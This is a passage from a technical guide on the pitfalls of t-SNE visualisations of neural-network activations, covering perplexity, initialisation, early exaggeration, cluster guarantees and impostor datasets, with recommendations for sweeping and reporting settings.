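Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, split the same expression into two forces. The part with $p_{ij}$ is attraction, which matters only between points that are neighbours in the activations. The part with $q_{ij}$ is repulsion, which acts between all pairs and depends only on the points' current positions on the plane.

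Repulsion fades faster with distance than attraction. For a pair at distance $d$, attraction is proportional to $d/(1+d^2)$ and repulsion to $d/(1+d^2)^2$, if we hold the total in the denominator of $q_{ij}$ fixed. As the distance grows from 1 to 10, attraction becomes about 5 times weaker and repulsion about 250 times weaker. Attraction can therefore still pull two neighbours back together if they drift far apart early in the process, which the earlier remedy for crowding did not allow.

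According to Böhm and colleagues, modern software simplifies the attraction by keeping only each point's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity, and setting the other affinities to zero. That means 90 neighbours at the default perplexity of 30, and it would mean nine at Raja and Vats's perplexity of 3. How far an activation lies beyond that limit doesn't affect the plot. If neither of two tasks had activations with neighbours in the other, moving the two groups twice as far apart would leave the forces the same.

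The exact distances to the remaining neighbours affect the plot less than the formulas suggest. Böhm and colleagues replaced the Gaussian affinities with a rule that gave two points a fixed affinity if either was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and none otherwise. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the plot was almost identical to the standard one. A t-SNE plot therefore depends largely on which points are neighbours. This makes it robust to small errors in the distances, but two sets of activations with similar lists of neighbours can also give similar plots even if their distances differ greatly.

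### Early exaggeration

Gradient descent from a random start can leave members of the same cluster stranded on opposite sides of the plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton's solution is to multiply all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant $\rho$ at the beginning, a trick they call early exaggeration. The gradient becomes

$$4\left[\rho\sum_j p_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,(\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j) - \sum_j q_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,(\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j)\right]$$

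so attraction is $\rho$ times as strong as usual and repulsion stays the same. Neighbours collect into tight clumps with a lot of empty space between them, and the clumps can then move past one another more easily. Once the factor returns to 1, t-SNE works on the true cost again and the clumps spread out.

Van der Maaten and Hinton used an exaggeration factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. Böhm and colleagues give today's default as a factor of 12 for 250 steps. When they kept a factor of 4 until the end, the digit clusters shrank and the white space between them grew considerably, so a paper that shows unusually compact clusters should state whether exaggeration was left on.

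### Many solutions and no fixed axes

Early exaggeration helps, but t-SNE may still not find the best layout. The function it minimizes has many local minima, which are layouts that no small movement of the points can improve even though a better layout exists. For example, a cluster may be stuck on the wrong side of the plot because it would have to pass through another cluster to reach a better place, which would temporarily increase the function's value.

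Different random starts can therefore produce different plots of the same activations. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times, at a perplexity of 2, on points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. Two runs produced an unbroken circle, and the other three broke the loop in different ways. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged this weakness but thought it minor, since the quality of the solutions varied little between runs in their experiments. Both observations can be true, because two layouts may fit the data almost equally well by t-SNE's measure and still put the clusters in different places. Before saying that the addition cluster lies beside the sentiment cluster, a researcher should at least check that it does so in several runs.

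The function that t-SNE minimizes depends only on the distances between points, so rotating or flipping the plot doesn't change its value. The axes therefore have no meaning, and de Bodt and colleagues suggest leaving out labels such as "t-SNE 1" and "t-SNE 2". They also recommend removing the tick marks, which imply that readers can measure the distances between clusters. Even if all the arithmetic prompts lie on the right of a plot, the network does not necessarily have a direction that represents arithmetic.

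### Where the colours come in

Standard t-SNE computes the layout from the activations alone, without task labels, and the researcher colours the points by task afterwards. When the colours match the clusters, that is a real finding about the activations, because the labels could not have influenced the layout.

SNE and t-SNE place points using the distances between them, without using labels. Hinton and Roweis ran SNE on images of the digits 0 to 4 and got quite clean groups. They had left out very similar pairs such as 3 and 5, and reported that SNE separated such pairs less cleanly when there were more classes. Van der Maaten and Hinton used t-SNE to plot 6,000 images of all ten digits and found almost perfect separation. In their plot of 400 photographs of 40 people, t-SNE split some people into two clusters, usually because they had turned their heads, changed their expression or put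 on glasses, which made the pixel distances between their photographs larger.

Labels can still affect a plot in other ways. De Bodt and colleagues describe supervised versions of methods like t-SNE, which use the labels to compute the distances or the layout. Some separation by colour is built into those plots, so readers need to know which version a paper used.

Researchers can also use the labels by accident when they choose which plot to publish. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running t-SNE several times and keeping the best map, because a visualisation is meant to show the structure in the data at hand. That is reasonable for exploration, particularly if "best" means the lowest value of t-SNE's objective function, which doesn't depend on the labels. But a researcher who keeps the run in which the task colours separate most cleanly, and then presents it as evidence that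 the tasks are separate, has used the labels to select that evidence.

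## Perplexity, starting positions and the choice of projection

t-SNE can produce very different plots of the same activations, depending on the perplexity, the starting positions of the points and the step at which the calculation stops. Perplexity often matters most, and a low value can make clusters appear in data that has none.

### Perplexity

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg and colleagues used t-SNE to plot 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to contain pronounced clusters. At 30, the points spread out evenly, which is more accurate because points in such a cloud are all roughly the same distance apart.

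The forces between the points explain the clumps. At a perplexity of 2, modern software attracts each point only to about six neighbours, while all points repel one another. A few points that happen to be near each other pull together, with very little attraction between them and the rest of the cloud. Raja and Vats's GPT-2 plot, at a perplexity of 3, could have the same problem.

High perplexities cause different problems. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two well-separated clusters, perplexities from 5 to 50 kept them apart, although their shapes varied. A perplexity of 100 merged them because it was larger than the number of points. In another test, a tight group of 75 points sat inside a second group of 75 that was 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 30, the plot showed one group surrounding the other. At 50, the outer group became a ring, which a reader could mistake for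 a one-dimensional loop.

The right perplexity also depends on sample size. For three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 reproduced the spacing well. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the tested perplexities did.

### Following one point across the gap

These demonstrations show that perplexity changes the plot, but they don't explain why a given point appears where it does. Unlike PCA, t-SNE has no fixed formula that turns any activation into a position.

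Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, constructed an approximate one. They run t-SNE on $n$ activations, freeze the positions $\mathbf{y}_1,\dots,\mathbf{y}_n$ and add one new activation, $\mathbf{x}$. They then look for the position $\mathbf{y}$ that minimises the part of t-SNE's cost that depends on the new point:

$$L(\mathbf{y};\mathbf{x}) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(\mathbf{x})\log\left(1+\lVert \mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2\right) + \log Z(\mathbf{y})$$

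Here $p_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the affinity between the new activation and $\mathbf{x}_i$, and $Z(\mathbf{y})$ is the sum of the scores of all pairs on the plane, including pairs with the new point. The first term attracts the new point to its neighbours, and the second repels it from every point. The position with the lowest $L$ is $f(\mathbf{x})$. Liu and colleagues call $f$ the leave-one-out map, or LOO-map, and use it to see where an activation goes on the plane as they move it smoothly through the original space.

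The method assumes that the existing points barely move when a new one joins them. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE again with one extra point and measured how far the others moved, relative to the overall size of the layout. For two simulated clusters, the average movement was 0.068 with 1,000 points and 0.034 with 5,000. They started each rerun from the first run's layout, so the test doesn't measure the larger differences between runs with separate random starts.

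For their main demonstration, they sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians in two dimensions and ran t-SNE at perplexities of 5 and 50. They found two kinds of distortion:

- At the low perplexity, the plot broke into many small fragments that do not exist in the data. They call this fracture-inducing discontinuity.
- Points from the region where the Gaussians overlap moved to the edges of two tight, well-separated clusters. They call this overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because the plot makes the points' membership look more certain than it is.

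They then moved an extra point in a straight line between the centres of the Gaussians, $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$:

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = t\,\mathbf{c}_1 + (1-t)\,\mathbf{c}_2$$

Between $t=0.47$ and $t=0.48$, the activation moved by only 1% of the distance between the centres, but the point's position on the plane jumped from one cluster to the other. Near halfway, $L$ has two low points, one in each cluster, and a slight change in $\mathbf{x}$ can change which is lower.

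The formula for attraction from the previous section, $d/(1+d^2)$, explains why the middle is unstable. Suppose two clusters lie at $-10$ and $10$ on a line, and a new point has equal affinity to both. At 0 the two pulls cancel. If the point moves to 1, the nearer cluster is 9 away and pulls with strength $9/82$, or 0.110, while the farther one is 11 away and pulls with strength $11/122$, or 0.090. The nearer cluster pulls harder, so the point keeps moving towards it. With SNE's Gaussian, attraction grows in proportion to distance, so the farther cluster would pull the point back to the middle. The heavy tails that relieve crowding therefore also help to empty the space between clusters.

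Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this for two groups of equal size that are far apart on the plane, centred at $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ and $-\boldsymbol{\theta}$. Up to constant factors, the force on a point near the middle is

$$\frac{\mathbf{y}_{\parallel}-\mathbf{y}_{\perp}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\theta}\rVert^2} + \frac{\varepsilon\,\boldsymbol{\theta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\theta}\rVert^2}$$

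where $\mathbf{y}_{\parallel}$ is the part of the point's position that lies along the line between the groups, $\mathbf{y}_{\perp}$ is the part at right angles to it, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the point's affinities favour the group at $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. The first term pushes the point along the line, away from the middle, and the second tips it towards the group it slightly favours.

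The fragments instead form because $L$ has many small, irregularly placed dips at a low perplexity, and points get stuck in them. When Liu and colleagues raised the perplexity in steps from 5 to 100, the number of dips fell and the extra point moved more smoothly.

### Ambiguous images in clean clusters

The overconfidence problem also affects activations from a trained network. Liu and colleagues recorded 512 activations from ResNet-18, an image classifier, for each of 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as deer and trucks. They plotted the images with t-SNE at a perplexity of 125. For some ambiguous images, the network divided its predicted probability among several classes, yet many of these images still appeared in well-separated clusters.

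In a second test, they combined 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes. At a perplexity of 100, some textures appeared inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars. In the original space, the activations of these textures resembled those of both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, so their membership was much less clear than it looked in the plot.

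A plot of tasks could mislead in the same way. A prompt that asks a model to add up the positive reviews in a list combines arithmetic with sentiment, and its activation might lie between those of the two tasks. t-SNE could still draw it inside one cluster, and a reader could not tell from the plot that the model had represented a mixture.

Liu and colleagues offer two scores for finding unreliable points without labels. The perturbation score detects overconfidence. To compute it, they shift an activation by a set distance in both directions along each of the first three principal components, and record the farthest its point moves on the plane. The singularity score detects fragments. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian matrix, which describes how sharply the t-SNE loss curves around a point's position. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a tiny change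 in the activation can move the point a long way.

The perturbation score identified the misplaced textures moderately well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kernel PCA, an existing method for spotting unusual data, scored 0.70. Computing the exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, though shortcuts cut this to about half a second. Computing singularity scores for all 5,000 images took 16 seconds.

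The singularity scores also give a rule for choosing the perplexity. The researcher runs t-SNE at a range of perplexities and averages the highest 5% of scores at each. As perplexity increases, this average falls steeply and then levels off. Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near this elbow in the curve and advise against much higher values, which can merge clusters and hide fine detail. In their three biological datasets, the rule gave 25 for 421 cells, 95 for 3,618 cells and 175 for 25,806 cells, so a default of 30 may be low for large samples.

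Their results are better evidence against very low perplexities than for the exact elbow. In the dataset of 3,618 cells, the correlation between distances to neighbours in the plot and in the data was 0.36 at a perplexity of 10, 0.41 at the elbow of 95 and 0.42 at 145. The plots at 30, 95 and 145 looked very similar.

The rule also does little to prevent overconfidence, which appeared in the CIFAR-10 plots at perplexities of 100 and 125. In another test, t-SNE at a perplexity of 150 split a continuous spiral sheet of 1,000 points into two pieces. Liu and colleagues add that their scores may miss distortions with other causes, including the starting positions.

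### Starting positions and seeds

Many current programs can start the points from a PCA plot, scaled down to a tiny size, instead of at random. Kobak and Linderman showed in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021) that the starting positions can matter more than the choice between t-SNE and UMAP. They sampled 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both produced a circle when t-SNE started from PCA and UMAP started from a related method called Laplacian eigenmaps.

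Kobak and Linderman were responding to a study that had found UMAP better than t-SNE at preserving the large-scale structure of data. That study had used a random start for t-SNE and an informative one for UMAP. They tried both kinds of start with both methods on the same three datasets, each with 320,000 to 820,000 cells. The table gives their correlations for each dataset in turn. The first set compares distances between points in the data with those on the plane, and the second compares the layout of the full dataset with layouts of random subsamples.

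| Method and start | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

UMAP's apparent advantage came from its starting positions. The third dataset also shows that a reproducible plot can be inaccurate. Starting from PCA, t-SNE gave almost the same layout for every subsample (0.92), but distances in that layout had little relation to distances in the data (0.28).

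The starting positions seem to affect where clusters appear more than whether they appear. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026), a paper on t-SNE variants for biological data, compared random starts generated from three different seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). The main clusters of cell types remained recognisable, but their relative positions changed. Across seven datasets, replacing the random start with an informative one changed the average silhouette score, a measure of how well groups separate, by at most about 0.0065.

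A fixed seed lets other people reproduce a plot, but it doesn't show that the plot is typical. Changing the seed may not test this if the program starts from PCA, because the points then begin in the same places each time. Running t-SNE from several random starts, or on several subsamples of the prompts, is a better test. How much the plots vary between runs can also depend on perplexity. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted a trefoil knot that came out differently from run to run at a perplexity of 2 but looked the same in all five runs at 50.

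### Learning rate, stopping and PCA first

The learning rate sets how far the points move at each step. A rate that is too low may leave the layout unfinished at the last step, and one that is too high may make the points overshoot good positions. Wattenberg and colleagues used a rate of 10 and 5,000 steps, and considered it most important to continue until the layout stops changing. They stopped four other runs early, after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, and the two clusters looked like thin lines or even single points. A reader could mistake these "pinched" shapes for unusually tight clusters. No number of steps is enough for every dataset, so the simplest check is to double the number and see whether the plot changes.

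De Bodt and colleagues recommend keeping the software's defaults for technical settings like these in most cases. But they say researchers should vary perplexity to bring out different aspects of the data, much as one adjusts the focus of a microscope.

Running PCA before t-SNE removes noise and saves time, but de Bodt and colleagues warn that it can change the result, especially if it discards much of the variance. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which aren't necessarily the ones that distinguish the tasks. If a few very large coordinates account for most of the variance, as in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, PCA will keep them but may discard a small, consistent difference between tasks. Researchers should report the share of variance they kept, and those with a few thousand points can easily run t-SNE without PCA for comparison.

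### What other projections add

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is an older alternative that tries to preserve every distance, large or small. The standard version, metric MDS, moves the points to minimise the total mismatch:

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert-\lVert \mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert\right)^2$$

Classical MDS, a simpler version of MDS, gives the same plot as PCA when it uses Euclidean distances. UMAP is much closer to t-SNE. It also keeps neighbours together, but de Bodt and colleagues explain that it pulls them together more strongly, so its clusters are more compact.

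| Method | What it tries to preserve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | As much variance as two straight axes can hold | Groups that differ along other axes overlap |
| Metric MDS | All pairwise distances | The plot blurs if most distances are similar |
| t-SNE | Nearest neighbours | Distances between clusters are unreliable |
| UMAP | Nearest neighbours | The same, with even tighter clusters |

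De Bodt and colleagues compared these methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had converted into 768-dimensional vectors. t-SNE and UMAP both produced meaningful clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised subtopics such as individual countries. PCA and MDS gave fuzzy plots with little useful structure, because the first two principal components captured less than 7% of the variance and the distances between paragraphs were too similar for MDS to reproduce in two dimensions. A PCA plot without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the activations have none.

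Their plots of 3,450 human genomes show the opposite weakness. t-SNE and UMAP grouped people by recent ancestry, but de Bodt and colleagues point out that these methods may put a child whose parents come from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with ambiguous images. In the PCA plot of the genomes, people from Central and South America, many of whom have mixed ancestry, appeared between the other groups.

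Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP makes a software error or a failed run less likely, but it can't rule out a distortion that both methods share. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with the overlapping Gaussians using UMAP and three similar methods (LargeVis, PaCMAP and TriMAP) and found both kinds of distortion in all four. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), which includes a review of 136 papers, also describes both methods as good at separating clusters and poor at preserving distances.

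Agreement with PCA is much more informative. PCA projects the points straight onto a plane, which can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. If two tasks are 5 units apart on an unscaled PCA plot, they are at least 5 units apart in the original space. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP guarantees this. The language clusters that Shao and colleagues found in Llama's early and late layers are more convincing because they also appeared with PCA.

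If PCA shows no gap, the clusters in the t-SNE plot might be separated along later components, which the researcher can plot in pairs, or t-SNE might have created them. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) reports that on a test dataset called *square*, t-SNE at its default perplexity of 30 created clusters and false empty regions that did not appear with PCA.

### A sweep to run and report

A researcher with 100 prompts from each of three tasks could check most of these settings in an afternoon. The layer, tokens and scaling of the activations should stay fixed so that only the t-SNE settings change.

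| Setting | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5, 15, 30, 50 and 80 | All five plots, with the main one marked |
| Start | PCA once and five random starts at each perplexity | Which clusters appear in every run |
| Steps | The default number and twice as many | Whether the layout had settled |
| PCA first | 50 dimensions and no reduction | The share of variance kept |
| Method | PCA and metric MDS as well as t-SNE | Any cluster that only t-SNE shows |

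The perplexities stop at 80 because each prompt has only 99 others from its own task.

De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting software versions and parameters, publishing the code and stating the range of settings tried. They also suggest reporting a measure of quality, such as the share of nearest neighbours that the plot preserves. For the plot itself, they advise using the same scale on both axes and drawing the points in random order so that one task's points don't cover another's.

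*Decision Tree and K-Means Analysis of Raman Spectra for Edible Oils* (2026) reports a sweep of this kind. The researchers measured how different oils scatter laser light and ran t-SNE at perplexities of 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 75. In one dataset the classes overlapped at every value, and the researchers concluded that the overlap was intrinsic to the data. The sweep rules out an unlucky choice of perplexity as the cause, but it can't show that the classes overlap in the original measurements, because every plot still reduced the data to two dimensions.

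*Spatial Induction Heads* is a good example of how to document a single plot. Its small transformers predict the next cell in a grid from a pattern of three earlier cells. The researchers took 800 activations for each of the eight patterns, half for each possible answer, which gave 6,400 points at each of five stages of the network. They state that they reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA and ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 30, a PCA start, an automatic learning rate, 1,000 steps and a seed of 42. They also list the remaining defaults and say that they shuffled the drawing order, so anyone with the model could reproduce the plots closely.

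In the plots, the activations clustered by pattern after the first layer and by answer after the second layer's attention step. The researchers warn that the plotted distances and clusters may not reflect the original activations, and that a lack of clusters doesn't mean the information is missing. They use linear probes for quantitative evidence and describe the plots as qualitative illustrations. They include plots for another architecture and other grid types, but report only one perplexity and one seed, so readers can't tell how much the clusters depend on those choices.

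### Choosing the cleanest plot

A sweep produces dozens of plots, and a researcher may be tempted to publish the one that separates the task colours most neatly. *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which people preferred visually striking plots to faithful ones, and colouring the points by class strengthened this preference. The danger is greater with t-SNE because some settings separate overlapping groups more than others, so the cleanest plot may come from the setting that distorts the activations most.

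Tuning a plot to known labels can be reasonable when the goal is to find candidates to check. In *J-PLUS* (2026), a search for unusual objects in a sky survey, astronomers adjusted the perplexity so that objects with similar known classifications appeared together. This helped them guess what nearby unclassified objects might be, and they checked the guesses against the objects' spectra. They also warned that t-SNE can create false clusters. A plot tuned this way is poor evidence that the known classes are distinct, because the researchers chose the setting that grouped them.

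A researcher who uses a plot as evidence that tasks are separate should choose its settings without looking at the task colours. Liu and colleagues' elbow rule sets the perplexity this way. The researcher can then choose the run with the lowest KL divergence at that perplexity, but can't use KL divergence to choose between perplexities, because changing the perplexity also changes the affinities that t-SNE is fitted to.

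A researcher who has already used the colours can choose the settings with half of the prompts and publish the plot of the other half. This guards against a lucky sample, but a distortion caused by the perplexity would probably appear in both halves, so readers still need to see the rest of the sweep.

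## How clusters, gaps and outliers in the plot relate to the activations

Even if the tasks form separate clusters in every plot of the sweep, the activations themselves may not lie in widely separated groups. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will show groups that are separate enough in the original data, but also that a wide gap in the plot is compatible with almost any gap in that data, including a tiny one.

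### When real clusters are sure to appear

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, gave one of the first guarantees. They count a dataset as clustered if every two points in the same cluster have an affinity of at least

$$p_{ij} \geq \frac{1}{10\,n\,m}$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $m$ is the size of the cluster. An average point has a total affinity of $1/n$. If it shared this equally among the members of its cluster, each would get about $1/(nm)$, so the condition asks for a tenth of an equal share.

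During early exaggeration, t-SNE strengthens the attraction between neighbours. If the points start close together and the settings suit the size of the dataset, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast in the plot. Its final size depends on how much affinity its points have to other clusters, so better-separated data gives tighter clusters. The usual software settings meet the requirements for up to about 20,000 points.

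The shrinking alone doesn't guarantee a useful plot, because two clusters could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that clusters stay apart under two stricter conditions. Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$, and a number $\gamma$ sets how much variation the conditions allow:

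- **Spherical:** squared distances within a cluster are at least $b/(1+\gamma)$, and every point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
- **Well separated:** squared distances between two clusters are at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger of their two values of $b$.

With high probability, t-SNE with early exaggeration then places every point at least twice as far from other clusters as from any member of its own.

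The required separation can be small compared with the size of the clusters. For Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, Arora and colleagues require the centres to be roughly $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the points lie about $d^{1/2}$ from their own centre. In 10,000 dimensions, the centres would be 10 apart and the points about 100 from their centre. Two points from the same cloud would then be about 141.4 apart, and two points from different clouds about 141.8. The constants and logarithms raise the real requirement, but t-SNE can still turn a slight difference in distance into an obvious gap.

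Both guarantees cover only the early exaggeration phase. Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that theorists also tend to use a much larger exaggeration factor than the standard 12. In their experiments, the layout at the end of that phase differed considerably from the final one.

Real data often fails the conditions too. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked them on several datasets that researchers regard as clearly clustered. At a perplexity of 30, 48% of same-cluster pairs in a collection of handwritten digits fell below Linderman and Steinerberger's threshold. None of the seven datasets they tested against Arora and colleagues' two conditions met both. Many of the failures come from long or curved clusters, where points at opposite ends have almost no affinity to each other. Activations from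 prompts of steadily increasing length or difficulty might form such a cluster. t-SNE may still plot data that fails the conditions well, as it often does with digits, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### The same plot from weaker clusters

To ask the question in reverse, we need a measure of how separate the original groups are. A common one is the silhouette score. For point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other points in its group, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. Its score is

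$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over all its points. An addition prompt at an average distance of 1 from other addition prompts and 2 from sentiment prompts scores $(2-1)/2$, or 0.5. A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart compared with their size, 0 means no separation, and a negative score means that the point is closer to another group than to its own.

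Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot does not reveal this score. For any grouped dataset, they can construct an "impostor" dataset whose score is any chosen fraction of the original's, however small. At every perplexity, t-SNE has the same possible final layouts for both datasets. In one example with two equal groups, the plot has a perfect score of 1, but the data can have any score between 0 and 1. They proved similar results for two other standard measures of clustering.

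Bergam and colleagues also proved that any final layout t-SNE can produce from a dataset can also come from the same number of nearly equidistant points. To demonstrate this, they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1%. Different changes gave strikingly different plots. They chose these changes deliberately, so the demonstration doesn't show that random variation would often produce such orderly pictures.

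### A constant that cancels

The cause is a property of the affinities. If we add a constant $c$ to every squared distance from point $i$, each term in the formula gains the same factor:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

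The factor cancels, so the affinities stay the same. The perplexity also stays the same, so t-SNE does not choose a different bandwidth.

We can see this with the earlier example, in which $A$, $B$ and $C$ lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 9 from $O$. Adding 100 to each gives:

| Neighbour of $O$ | Distance before | Distance after | Affinity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1.00 | 10.05 | 0.615 |
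| $B$ | 1.41 | 10.10 | 0.373 |
| $C$ | 3.00 | 10.44 | 0.011 |

$C$ was three times as far from $O$ as $A$ was, but is now only about 1.04 times as far. Its affinity is still about 1/55 of $A$'s.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance can greatly lower the silhouette score while leaving the t-SNE plot unchanged. For example, if every distance within a task is 1 and every distance between tasks is 2, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance increases the distances to about 10.05 and 10.20, and the score falls to about 0.015.

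Multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the plot either, so we can combine the two steps. For example, dividing squared distances of 1, 2 and 9 by 1,000 and then adding 1 to each gives 1.001, 1.002 and 1.009, which are nearly equal. We could do this to any dataset, so any t-SNE plot could have come from nearly equidistant points.

One way to lengthen all the distances at once is to give each point an extra coordinate of its own, where it has the value $\sqrt{c/2}$ and every other point has 0. Any two points then differ in two extra coordinates, which adds $c/2 + c/2 = c$ to their squared distance. In general, an impostor for $n$ points needs up to $n-1$ dimensions. gpt2's activations have 768 dimensions, so any dataset with up to 769 prompts has an impostor in the same space.

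Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change which points are closest. If nine of an addition prompt's ten nearest neighbours are also addition prompts, the same ten points are still its nearest neighbours after we add 100 to every squared distance. Neighbour purity, the share of a point's nearest neighbours that come from the same task, therefore stays the same while the silhouette score falls sharply. Bergam and colleagues saw this in an impostor they built from measurements of 2,638 blood cells. The distances between cell types were much less distinct than in the real data, but every cell's neighbours were in the same order.

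Whether the impostor's clusters are false thus depends on what "separate" means. Its tasks differ consistently, and a researcher could find the difference by looking at neighbours, but the tasks aren't far apart compared with the spread within each one.

Truly equidistant points contain no groups. Li and Mossel proved that the best layout for them, by t-SNE's own measure, puts every point in the same place. In practice, t-SNE may settle on a worse layout. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, studied data that looks the same from every direction and found infinitely many layouts in which the forces balance, some of them with spurious clusters. Their main result depends on two unproved conjectures, and t-SNE wouldn't necessarily stop at a layout just because its forces balance.

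Rerunning t-SNE may not reveal that a cluster is false. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters change from run to run on some datasets, but on others the plots are extremely stable even though they overfit noise.

### Why ignoring the constant can help

The same property helps with distance concentration, the tendency of distances in high-dimensional data to become more alike. In *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* (2011), Lee and Verleysen argued that SNE and its successors outperform older methods largely because added constants do not affect them. In *Two key properties of dimensionality reduction methods* (2014), they found that giving older methods a similar resistance to distance concentration, along with a second property those methods lacked, improved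 their results significantly.

Independent random noise in the activations has little effect on t-SNE because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates, it adds about $2ds^2$, and this amount varies from pair to pair by about $\sqrt{2/d}$ of its average, or 5% in 768 dimensions. If the noise adds 100 on average, the amount typically varies by about 5. That would hide the difference between squared distances of 1 and 2, but a difference of 50 between tasks would remain visible.

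Bergam and colleagues found the same pattern with two Gaussian clusters. As they raised the number of dimensions from 250 to 4,000, the points became almost equidistant, but the t-SNE plot hardly changed. They accept that this stability can help filter out noise.

The variation that t-SNE filters out of a network's activations may matter to the computation. Two addition prompts contain different numbers, for example, and the model must use those numbers to calculate the answers. If each prompt's activation differs from the others mainly in ways specific to that prompt, t-SNE can discount most of this variation and produce a plot in which points group mainly by task. The task would make a consistent difference to the activations, but a reader could greatly overestimate how much of the activation depends on it.

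### What PCA changes

Running PCA first makes the cancellation inexact. Adding a constant to all squared distances raises the variance along every principal component by the same amount, so the components keep their order but their variances become more alike. If the first and fiftieth components had variances of 100 and 1, and the constant added 100 to each, their ratio would fall from 100 to about 2. The minor components would have much more influence on the distances that t-SNE receives. Discarding the remaining components also removes their share of the constant.

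Applying PCA before t-SNE makes it harder, but not impossible, to build datasets that have similar plots but very different silhouette scores. Bergam and colleagues still obtained a series of such datasets when they tested several levels of PCA on 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions. A researcher who uses PCA should therefore calculate the silhouette score on both the original and the reduced activations, because PCA may have made the groups more distinct.

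### Clusters that the plot misses

t-SNE can also fail to show groups that are there. Yang and colleagues found five large datasets, including sensor readings from the space shuttle and radar measurements of forests, in which t-SNE showed no major clusters. For each dataset, they had sorted the table of affinities by cluster and found that the high values fell mostly within clusters. The information was therefore present in the numbers that t-SNE tries to match.

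Perplexities from 10 to 150 did not reveal the major clusters in the three smallest datasets. These had between 58,000 and about 127,000 points, so even a perplexity of 150 covers a tiny share of each, and larger values might have helped. Better optimisation did not help, since one alternative algorithm reached a lower KL divergence on all three datasets and still showed no major clusters. A different plotting method showed the clusters clearly, although its layouts had a higher KL divergence than t-SNE's. Choosing the run with the lowest divergence keeps the task labels out of the decision, as the previous section recommended, but it does not guarantee the plot that shows the groups best.

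A single extra point can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot barely changed.

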